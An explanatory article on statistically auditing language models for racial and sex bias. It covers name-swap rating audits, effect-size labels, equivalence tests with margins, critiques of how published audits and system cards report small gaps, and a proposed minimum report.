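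A gap too small to justify one employer's effort to correct it may still justify the developer's, because a developer can correct the model once and the correction applies to every later decision. A systematic gap also keeps hurting the same group, whereas random variation sometimes helps a person and sometimes hurts them.

Comparing the effect of sex with that of an irrelevant detail, such as list order, seems to favour the lenient view. When the outcome was desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models Rozado tested chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the first-listed candidate 57.2% of the time. An employer who tolerates the effect of list order might wonder why a slightly smaller effect of sex is worse.

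Unlike a racial gap, an order effect doesn't burden any particular group, and the employer can cancel it by shuffling the candidates. An irrelevant detail, such as an applicant's hobby, is more useful as a clue to the cause. If changing the hobby moves the average rating as much as changing the race suggested by the name, the auditor should check whether the racial gap persists with new names and profiles. If it does, the hobby effect is a second flaw in the model and not a reason to dismiss the racial gap.

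These cases suggest deciding whether treatment differs separately from whether to act on the difference. An auditor can describe a well-established gap of any size as a difference in treatment, then judge whether it calls for action by comparing it with a margin, the smallest gap the auditor decided in advance would matter.

### What effect-size labels measure

Many researchers take their margin from conventional labels. These apply to the standardized difference, or Cohen's *d*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

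$$d = \frac{\text{mean gap}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

Elbouanani and colleagues had 1.9 billion data points, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant, so they used *d* to judge which differences were important. They call a *d* below 0.2 negligible, from 0.2 to 0.5 small, from 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and 0.8 or more large.

The same gap of 0.05 points gives a different *d* depending on how much the ratings vary:

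| Standard deviation of the ratings | *d* for a gap of 0.05 | Gap needed for *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 1.07 (invented audit) | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If their applicants had been more alike, the standard deviation might have been 0.5, and the same gap would have had a *d* two and a half times as large. An auditor could therefore make a gap look smaller by adding very weak and very strong applicants to the pool. The "negligible" label also covers a wide range of gaps. At a standard deviation of 1.3, it applies until the net change reaches 26 one-point moves per 100 ratings.

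The result also depends on which standard deviation the auditor uses. For paired comparisons, Elbouanani and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the differences. Doing the same in the invented audit would raise *d* from 0.05 to 0.13. When they compared groups of politicians, they first averaged each politician's scores over many sentences, which removed most of the variation. Right-wing and far-right politicians scored only 0.09 below centrist and left-wing ones, in units of the standard deviation between names in a single sentence. But the averages varied so little that this gap gave a *d* of 0.96, which counts as large.

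Researchers don't always follow their own labels either. Elbouanani and colleagues report that newer Qwen models are slightly more biased than older ones, with a *d* of 0.054, well inside the range they call negligible.

The labels take no account of what is at stake. Cohen's *h* is a version of the measure for two percentages. Applied to the callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, it gives

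$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.0965} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{0.0645} \approx 0.12$$

The usual threshold for a small effect is again 0.2, so under these labels one of the best-known findings of hiring discrimination would count as negligible, even though employers called back the White-sounding names 50% more often, about the same advantage as eight more years of experience. The 1% rule that Shrestha and colleagues use has the same weakness, since with two groups of equal size, explaining 1% of the variation corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2.

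### Other ways to set a margin

Organisations that use computers to mark exam essays have had to decide how far a machine's scores may differ from a person's. According to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a widely used limit is 0.15 standard deviations between the machine's average and the human average. This limit comes from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. With a standard deviation of 1.3, it is about 0.20 rating points. Under the same framework, the machine's agreement with a human marker may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two human markers.

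The limit of 0.15 doesn't transfer well to a name audit, because it applies to the difference between machine and human scores, not the difference between groups. A machine could score one group 0.15 standard deviations higher than people do on average, and another group 0.15 lower. Each group would be right at the limit, but the machine would have moved them 0.30 standard deviations apart, or 0.39 rating points. This is a real concern, as *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between machine and human averages for certain demographic groups on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. A comparison with people also misses any bias the machine shares with them, so a machine that perfectly copies human markers who penalise a group will pass.

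Another benchmark is the difference between human raters. For one question in their study, Casabianca and colleagues report that the first human rater's scores averaged 1.43 and the second's averaged 1.40, on a scale from 0 to 2. The equivalent difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is 0.06 points, about the size of the gap in the invented audit. Perhaps schools that accept a difference of this size between trained raters should also accept it between names.

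But a strict rater lowers everyone's scores, while a gap between names affects only one group. The benchmark also depends on whether the auditor compares the raters' averages or their scores on individual answers. The two raters had similar averages but often disagreed about individual answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82, so the differences between them had a standard deviation of about 0.38, or 0.76 points on a five-point scale. Almost any model would pass if the margin were 0.76.

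A margin based on the actual cut-off is the easiest to defend because it concerns what happens to people. An employer might decide that two extra interviews per 100 applicants would matter, then compare selection rates at the cut-off it uses. Choosing two is still a judgement, and the result may no longer hold if the employer changes the cut-off. This approach also needs a lot of data. Suppose changing the name moves 7 of every 100 profiles across the cut-off, as many up as down. The auditor would need about 1,500 profiles for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than two percentage points.

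### How an equivalence test works

In an ordinary significance test, the auditor assumes that the gap is zero, and a small or noisy audit will often fail to disprove that. If the auditor uses an equivalence test instead, the starting assumption is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, so good data are needed to show that it is smaller.

Take the less stable model from the discussion of repeated runs, with 400 profiles and four runs per name:

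1. Choose the margin before looking at the ratings. Here it is 0.10 points in either direction.
2. Calculate the mean gap and its standard error, which are 0.05 and 0.021.
3. Compare the gap with the upper margin. It is 0.05 below +0.10, or 2.4 standard errors. If the true gap were 0.10, an estimate this low would occur with a probability of 0.008.
4. Compare the gap with the lower margin. It is 0.15 above −0.10, more than seven standard errors, so the probability is practically zero.
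5. Use the larger probability, 0.008, as the p-value. It is below 0.05, so the auditor concludes that the true gap is smaller than 0.10 in both directions.

Checking a 90% confidence interval is a quicker way to reach the same answer. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.016 to 0.084, and the model passes if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two comparisons allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

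The gap in this example is also 2.4 standard errors from zero, with an ordinary p-value of about 0.015. It therefore differs from zero but is still within the margin, and these two results are compatible.

The original audit of 100 profiles measured the same gap of 0.05, but its 90% interval runs from −0.01 to +0.11, so the auditor can conclude neither that the gap differs from zero nor that it is smaller than 0.10. The larger audit would also support neither conclusion if the auditor included the uncertainty from using only five names per group, which, by the earlier calculation, widens its 90% interval to the same range.

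How many profiles the auditor needs depends on how close the true gap is to the margin. If the paired differences vary as much as they do in the invented audit, the auditor needs about 130 profiles for an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, and about 380 when it is 0.05.

The margin can decide the verdict even when the data stay the same. Here is the interval from 0.016 to 0.084 again, for a model whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3:

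| Source of the margin | Margin in rating points | Is the interval within it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's label for a negligible effect | 0.26 | Yes |
| Limit from essay scoring | 0.20 | Yes |
| Gap that Lukk found in aid requests | 0.09 | Yes |
| Difference between two human raters' averages | 0.06 | No |

An auditor who chose among these margins after seeing the interval could get either answer. Publishing the upper end of the interval, 0.084, lets readers apply their own margin.

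### A margin copied from an earlier audit

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin at 0.090 points, the advantage Lukk reported for Black claimants. Their own hiring gap was 0.047 points, and the upper end of its 90% interval was 0.084, below the margin. The equivalence test gave a p-value of .029, so they could rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's.

The test passes only narrowly, since it would have failed with a margin of 0.08. The interval also leaves out the sources of variation discussed earlier. If the gap typically varied by 0.1 points from profile to profile, the interval's upper end would rise to about 0.11 and the test would fail.

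The result also depends on which models are included. When Vohra and Ravikiran left out Gemini, the only model whose reasoning they could not switch off, the gap rose from 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations. The 95% interval then reached 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.11 points. The narrower interval used for an equivalence test would probably have extended past 0.090 as well.

Even a comfortable pass would be little evidence about harm, because Lukk measured how large a gap was, not how large a gap has to be to hurt someone. Ruling out a gap of 0.090 points is reassuring only if a gap that size is harmful, and in that case a gap of 0.084 is hardly safe either. Copying the margin from an earlier audit also makes the test easier to pass the more biased the earlier models were. Lukk's estimate was uncertain too, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.14, and Vohra and Ravikiran's test would have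 failed with a margin of 0.05.

The margin does suit their question, which was whether Lukk's findings carry over to other fields. They took the margin for their equivalence test on hiring rankings from Lukk in the same way. Using a number from someone else's paper also kept them from picking one that suited their own results.

### Equivalence tests in a medical audit

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* applied equivalence tests on a much larger scale, to 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning switched on or off. None of the paper's 1,386 comparisons with White men remained significant after correction across the whole study. The equivalence tests then checked whether the differences in pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, and in opioid decisions were small enough to ignore.

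The researchers set the margin for pain ratings at one point, half of the roughly two-point change that earlier research found clinically important. Every pain difference in the study was within that margin. They concede that it is generous, because the two-point figure came from changes within individual patients with chronic pain and not from differences between groups. It looks even more generous by Cohen's labels. On six of the cases, each model's ratings had a standard deviation of only about one point, so a one-point difference would have had a *d* of about 1, which counts as large.

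They therefore tried smaller margins too. These are the results for the 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written descriptions of patients in pain:

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.5 points | 238 of 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 of 238 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 of 238 |
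| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 222 of 238 |
| High dose recommended | 5 percentage points | 118 of 238 |

The one exception among the pain ratings narrowly missed and would have passed with a margin of 0.253. A quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10 equals 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these results meet the margin in the worked example. The largest pain difference the researchers measured on these cases was 0.17 points, or about 0.07 on a five-point scale.

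The opioid results are much weaker. To include every comparison, the margin would have to be 16.3 percentage points for offering an opioid and 15.7 for recommending a high dose. On the six cases the researchers wrote with an AI model's help, four of the models could have had differences of about 20 points. Failing an equivalence test means only that the data can't rule out a difference, not that one exists. But even passing with a margin of 10 points isn't very reassuring here, because 9 more patients per 100 could still receive opioids in one group than in another.

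A model can also pass an equivalence test because the test leaves little room for its answers to differ between groups. In 9 of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so it could hardly offer one to other groups more often. In each of the six other cases, Llama 3.2 gave the same pain rating whoever the patient was, and the researchers call its result uninformative. In a pilot, they included the patient's own pain rating in the description, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Those answers would have passed an equivalence test without the models assessing anyone's pain.

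When the researchers stated the patient's race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points. They call a shift of a few hundredths of a point "clinically negligible", but add that stating a patient's race did affect the output.

The choice of model and settings had far larger effects. The share of White men who got the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the configuration, and switching on reasoning moved one model's average pain rating by about half a point. The researchers warn that these differences are not on the same scale as the differences between patients. Still, a hospital would probably improve care more by choosing the right model and settings than by removing a racial gap of 0.03 points.

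### Four possible verdicts

An ordinary test and an equivalence test answer different questions, so together they allow four verdicts:

| | Within the margin | Not shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from zero | Real but small | Real and possibly large enough to matter |
| Not shown to differ from zero | No gap that matters | Inconclusive |

Published audits with ratings from 1 to 5 provide an example of each. The 90% intervals below are calculated from the published results, and the margin is 0.10 points:

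| Audit | Mean gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran, lending | +0.045 | +0.02 to +0.07 | Real but small |
| Lukk, charitable aid | +0.09 | +0.05 to +0.13 | Real and possibly large enough to matter |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, triage | +0.003 | −0.01 to +0.02 | No gap that matters |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, rerun of Lukk's aid requests | +0.193 | −0.09 to +0.48 | Inconclusive |

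Significance alone does not distinguish the last two audits, since neither found a significant gap. But the triage audit rules out any gap larger than about 0.02 points, while the rerun is compatible with a gap of almost half a point. In Lukk's audit, the advantage for Black claimants is very unlikely to be zero, but the interval extends to both sides of the 0.10 margin, so the advantage could be smaller or larger than the margin. The auditor could say that the gap exceeds the margin only if the entire interval were above 0.10.

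The strict and lenient views lead to different conclusions only when a gap is real but small. The lending result is such a case if it is treated as the only test. After Vohra and Ravikiran's correction for 36 tests, it no longer differs significantly from zero, and the verdict becomes "no gap that matters". The correction doesn't change the conclusion under the lenient view, since the gap is below 0.10 either way, but under the strict view, whether the audit found discrimination depends on which tests are corrected together.

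## How audits report small differences, and what a report should contain

To reach any of the four verdicts, a reader needs the gap, its standard error and a margin. Many auditors publish less than that. Here is the result of the invented audit in six common forms:

| Form | Invented audit | What a reader can work out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rating points | +0.05 | A net five one-point moves per 100 ratings | Precision, and where on the scale ratings moved |
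| Standardized difference | 0.05 | The gap relative to the spread of ratings | The gap in points, unless the auditor gives the standard deviation |
| p-value | 0.20 | Whether the gap passes the 5% threshold | Size and direction |
| Flip rate | 15% | A limit on how large the gap can be | Direction, and how many flips are noise |
| Largest gap between groups | 0.05 | A limit on every other gap | Which group gained, and how much is chance |
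| Single bias score (average absolute gap) | 0.05 | A rough ranking of models | Direction, groups and chance |

The last two figures are the same because the invented audit has only two groups.

A gap in rating points with a 95% interval is the most useful of these formats. Vohra and Ravikiran give their hiring gap as +0.047 points, with an interval from +0.002 to +0.092. Dividing the interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error, 0.023, which a reader can use to calculate the p-value or run an equivalence test with another margin. Vohra and Ravikiran also give the gap as 0.04 standard deviations. Converting that back to points with their standard deviation of 1.32 gives 0.053, about an eighth too high because the 0.04 is rounded.

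Standardized differences are especially hard to interpret when an auditor repeats the same prompt. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign emergency calls a priority level from 1 to 5. Most of their demographic cues were descriptions, such as "a Black man", rather than names. They sent each version of a call 30 times at temperature 0 and calculated Cohen's *d* using the spread of those answers.

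Suppose a model always answers 3 without the description, and answers 4 in three of the 30 runs with it. The gap is 0.1 levels and *d* is about 0.46, close to a medium effect. If the model instead answers 4 every time with the description, the gap is a full level, but neither set of answers varies, so *d* is undefined.

A p-value alone is even less informative. A p-value of 0.20 can come from a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.039 or a gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.39. The main text of *Can AI Judge You?* reports no statistically significant association between surname group and scores, but gives no estimate or interval. A reader of that passage can't tell whether the study ruled out a large gap or was too imprecise to find one.

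A flip rate limits how large the mean gap can be. If 15% of ratings change, each by one point, the mean gap must be between −0.15 and +0.15.

### OpenAI's study of answers to users

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied answers rather than ratings, testing whether ChatGPT responds to users differently depending on their names. They call this first-person fairness because it concerns the person using the chatbot, not an applicant someone else is judging. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so they could send the same opening message with different names stored. Their data included 1.1 million private prompts from paying users.

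They measured harmful stereotypes in four steps:

1. Generate one answer under a random name from each of two groups, such as women and men.
2. Show both answers to a second language model without revealing who got which. Ask whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither.
3. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order, and average the results.
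4. Subtract the share of pairs that run against the stereotype from the share that match it.

Subtracting the share of pairs that reverse a stereotype from the share that match it removes chance differences. For example, one user asked for simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone, 25% of pairs will match the stereotype of women in education and men in engineering, and 25% will reverse it, so the net rate is zero.

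Now suppose women get education projects 60% of the time and men 50%. The stereotype appears in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and its reverse in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The net rate is 10%, the difference between 60% and 50%. The flip rate would be 50% in both cases, so it would not reveal the effect.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a public summary of the study, reports a harmful stereotype rate of around 0.1% of cases. This is a net rate, so one pair per 1,000 could mean one stereotyped pair and no reversed ones, or 21 stereotyped and 20 reversed. The summary also gives a figure of less than 1%, which is a share of only the cases where the name changed the answer.

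The average also hides differences between tasks. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the rate for gender was above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The results for race are harder to trust because the second model's judgements matched people's less often for race than for gender, where they agreed more than 90% of the time. The lower rates for race could therefore partly reflect stereotypes that the second model missed.

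The 0.1% and the invented audit's net five moves per 100 ratings count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT is 50 times less biased. Ratings have an order, since a 4 is better than a 3, but engineering projects don't rank above education projects. The 0.1% is also an average over ordinary requests, including many where a name could hardly matter, such as a question about arithmetic. An auditor would have to ask ChatGPT to rate people to learn its mean gap.

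The rate is better suited to comparing versions of a model using the same method. Eloundou and colleagues found that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in finished models than in the same models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Outsiders can't recalculate the results because the prompts are private, but OpenAI published the system messages it used so that others could run similar tests.

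### System cards from 2026

Developers publish safety reports called system cards alongside new models. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that its first-person fairness method had become part of its standard evaluations. But the first nine sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which cover subjects such as health, hallucinations and alignment, have no heading for bias or fairness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities early on.

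Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on bias. Its three headings are political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In the summary of its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the results on usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity together as "mixed" compared with the previous model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins with safeguards and then covers misuse, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

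None of these headings refers to a test that puts different names on the same application, though a company may run such a test without giving it a heading. A score on multiple-choice questions can't be converted into rating points, even with an interval and a sample size, and a word like "mixed" applied to three subjects together gives no information about names. Employers who want to know a model's mean gap should plan to measure it themselves.

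### Four audits compared

Academic audits give more detail, but they differ in what they include:

| Audit | Size of the gap | Uncertainty | Repeated prompts | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating points | 95% intervals | No separate allowance in the intervals | 36 |
| Keita and colleagues | Dollars and percent | 95% intervals | Small baseline test | 555 for each of two recruiter roles |
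| Guey and colleagues | Priority levels | Significance levels | 30 runs per version | 330 |
| *Can AI Judge You?*, surnames | Not in the main text | "No statistically significant" association | 20 runs per résumé without names | Not in the main text |

The dispatch audit includes 330 tests, one for each combination of model, call and language. If no real differences existed, about 16 would still pass the 5% threshold. The audit has many runs but only five pairs of calls for each type of cue, so its results are stronger evidence about those calls than about emergency calls in general.

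Vohra and Ravikiran come closest to a complete account. They give a minimum detectable effect and a margin, and release their prompts and raw responses. Their main omission is a noise floor.

### A minimum report

Ten items would let a reader check a small gap and apply a different standard to it:

1. The exact model version, dates, prompt and settings, including temperature and reasoning.
2. Every name and profile, and which names appeared on which profiles.
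3. The number of ones, twos, threes, fours and fives for each group, and the number of requests without a usable rating.
4. The paired gap in rating points, its 95% interval, and the unit that the calculation treats as independent.
5. The noise floor under each group's names.
6. The number of comparisons, including any that the summary omits.
7. The minimum detectable effect.
8. The margin, when the auditor chose it, and why.
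9. The selection rates at the employer's cut-off, or at every cut-off if the auditor doesn't know which one the employer uses.
10. The raw ratings, with one row per request.

A report should state each model's settings, because auditors can't always keep them equal. Keita and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0.5 and Mistral at 0, and they warn that Mistral's results are not directly comparable with the others.

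Missing ratings can create a gap by themselves. Suppose a model would give 100 applicants the same ratings under Black-associated and White-associated names, with a mean of 3.40, but refuses to rate two of them under the Black-associated names. If both would have received a 1, the mean for those names rises to 338/98 = 3.45. The auditor can prevent this by dropping the same two applicants under the White-associated names. Guey and colleagues report missing answers separately so that readers can see whether a model refuses more often when a call mentions a group.

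If an auditor can't release the raw ratings, perhaps because the applications are real, 25 counts preserve most of the information. Each cell here is a number of profiles in the invented audit:

| Rating under White-associated name | Black-associated: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
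| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

A reader can use this table to calculate the mean gap, its paired standard error, the flip rate and the selection rates at every cut-off. At a cut-off of 4, for example, five profiles pass only under the Black-associated name and two pass only under the White-associated name. The table works for one run per name. With several runs, the auditor should instead publish each profile's average rating under each group's names, because the counts no longer show which ratings belong together.

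### A model paragraph and two misleading ones

This is how an auditor could report the invented audit. The model, the names, the reruns and the reason for the margin are also invented:

> Model X (version of 1 October 2026, temperature 1, reasoning off) rated 100 job applications from 1 to 5, once under a White-associated name and once under a Black-associated name, with ten names per group. The mean rating was 3.40 under White-associated names and 3.45 under Black-associated names, a paired gap of +0.05 points (95% interval −0.03 to +0.13, with applications as the independent unit). Ten ratings were higher under the Black-associated name, five were lower and 85 were the same. When the model rated 30 of the applications five times under each name, its answers differed 13% of the time under the same name and 15% of the time between names. At the employer's cut-off of 4, 53% passed under Black-associated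 names and 50% under White-associated names, a difference of 3 percentage points (−2 to +8). The audit made no other comparisons. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.11 points. The employer set a margin of 0.10 points in advance because a gap that size, if it all fell at the cut-off, would mean ten more interviews per 100 applicants for one group. The 90% interval for the gap (−0.01 to +0.11) extends past the margin, so the result is inconclusive. The full prompt, the names, the rating counts for each group and all the ratings are in the attached files.

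An audit could report the same data under the headline "The model is biased in favour of Black applicants". Doing so would present the bias as an established fact, although the estimate is 1.3 standard errors from zero and the interval includes small gaps in the other direction. It would also omit the size of the gap, which amounts to five points spread over 100 applications.

"No bias was found" is just as misleading, because the audit could easily have missed a gap as large as the employer's own margin. Wording like this is common in summaries. Eloundou and colleagues write that they did not find statistically significant differences in answer quality between genders, but OpenAI says in its public summary that the study "found no difference". *Can AI Judge You?* mentions "little or no bias in any of the LLMs we tested" in its introduction, but later states that differences may still exist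 for particular combinations of model and job.

Vohra and Ravikiran report their hiring gap more carefully. They describe it as not statistically significant after correction, rather than as zero, and warn against reading their results as proof of fairness.

### Selective reporting and preregistration

Even a complete paragraph can mislead if the auditor ran ten audits and reported only one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured Black-associated names by 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro disfavoured them by 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.02. An auditor who published only one of these models could report either a statistically significant advantage or almost none.

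Auditors have similar freedom in choosing which outcome to measure. When Keita and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini act as a regular recruiter, its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions of the résumés. Across their models, the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men. They point out that a model would look different depending on which output an auditor chose. They also recalculated their salary results in 48 ways, varying which answers to keep and how to treat extreme values, and the gap between men and women remained.

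Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting any ratings, the auditor publishes a dated plan that states the main comparison, the names and profiles, the number of runs, the margin and the rules for excluding answers. The auditor can still explore the data afterwards but has to label those results as exploratory.

Vohra and Ravikiran specified only one main test in advance, the comparison of ratings with rankings in hiring, so their gap of 0.047 is a secondary result. After seeing the first estimates, they collected 12,000 more ranking observations, disclosed the decision and kept the new data separate from the 36 planned comparisons.

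They write that they fixed their margins beforehand, but they say this in a passage about work they did after the main analysis, so a reader can't tell whether they chose the margin of 0.090 before or after they saw the rating gap of 0.047. A dated public plan would show which came first.

A plan made in advance can also contain mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran's planned design included a schedule that gave Black-associated names the weaker applications, and they found the problem only by checking the data. They were right to depart from the plan and run a corrected version, and because they published both versions, readers can judge the change.

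### Whether long requirements deter auditors

A small charity or a local employer might decide not to run an audit if the report must contain ten items. Companies also have a reason to prefer a short, vague report, since detailed results give critics and lawyers more evidence to use against them. An incomplete audit can still be better than none, especially if it finds a large gap.

Most of the ten items take little extra work. The auditor already has the prompt, the names and the ratings, and a short program can calculate the gap, the interval and the selection rates. Measuring the noise floor requires more data. Rerunning 30 profiles five times under both names adds 300 ratings to the 200 in the invented audit, but software can collect them. Choosing a margin requires no computation, though the auditor may need to have a difficult conversation with the employer.

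The requirements can also depend on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor who tests 20 profiles and finds that a model rates each one a point lower under Black-associated names can publish the prompts and ratings without a margin or a power calculation. An auditor who wants to tell employers that a tool is safe to use needs a margin, an interval that lies inside it, and selection rates at the cut-off. An auditor who finds a gap of 0.05 with 20 profiles can publish the 25 counts and call the result a pilot.
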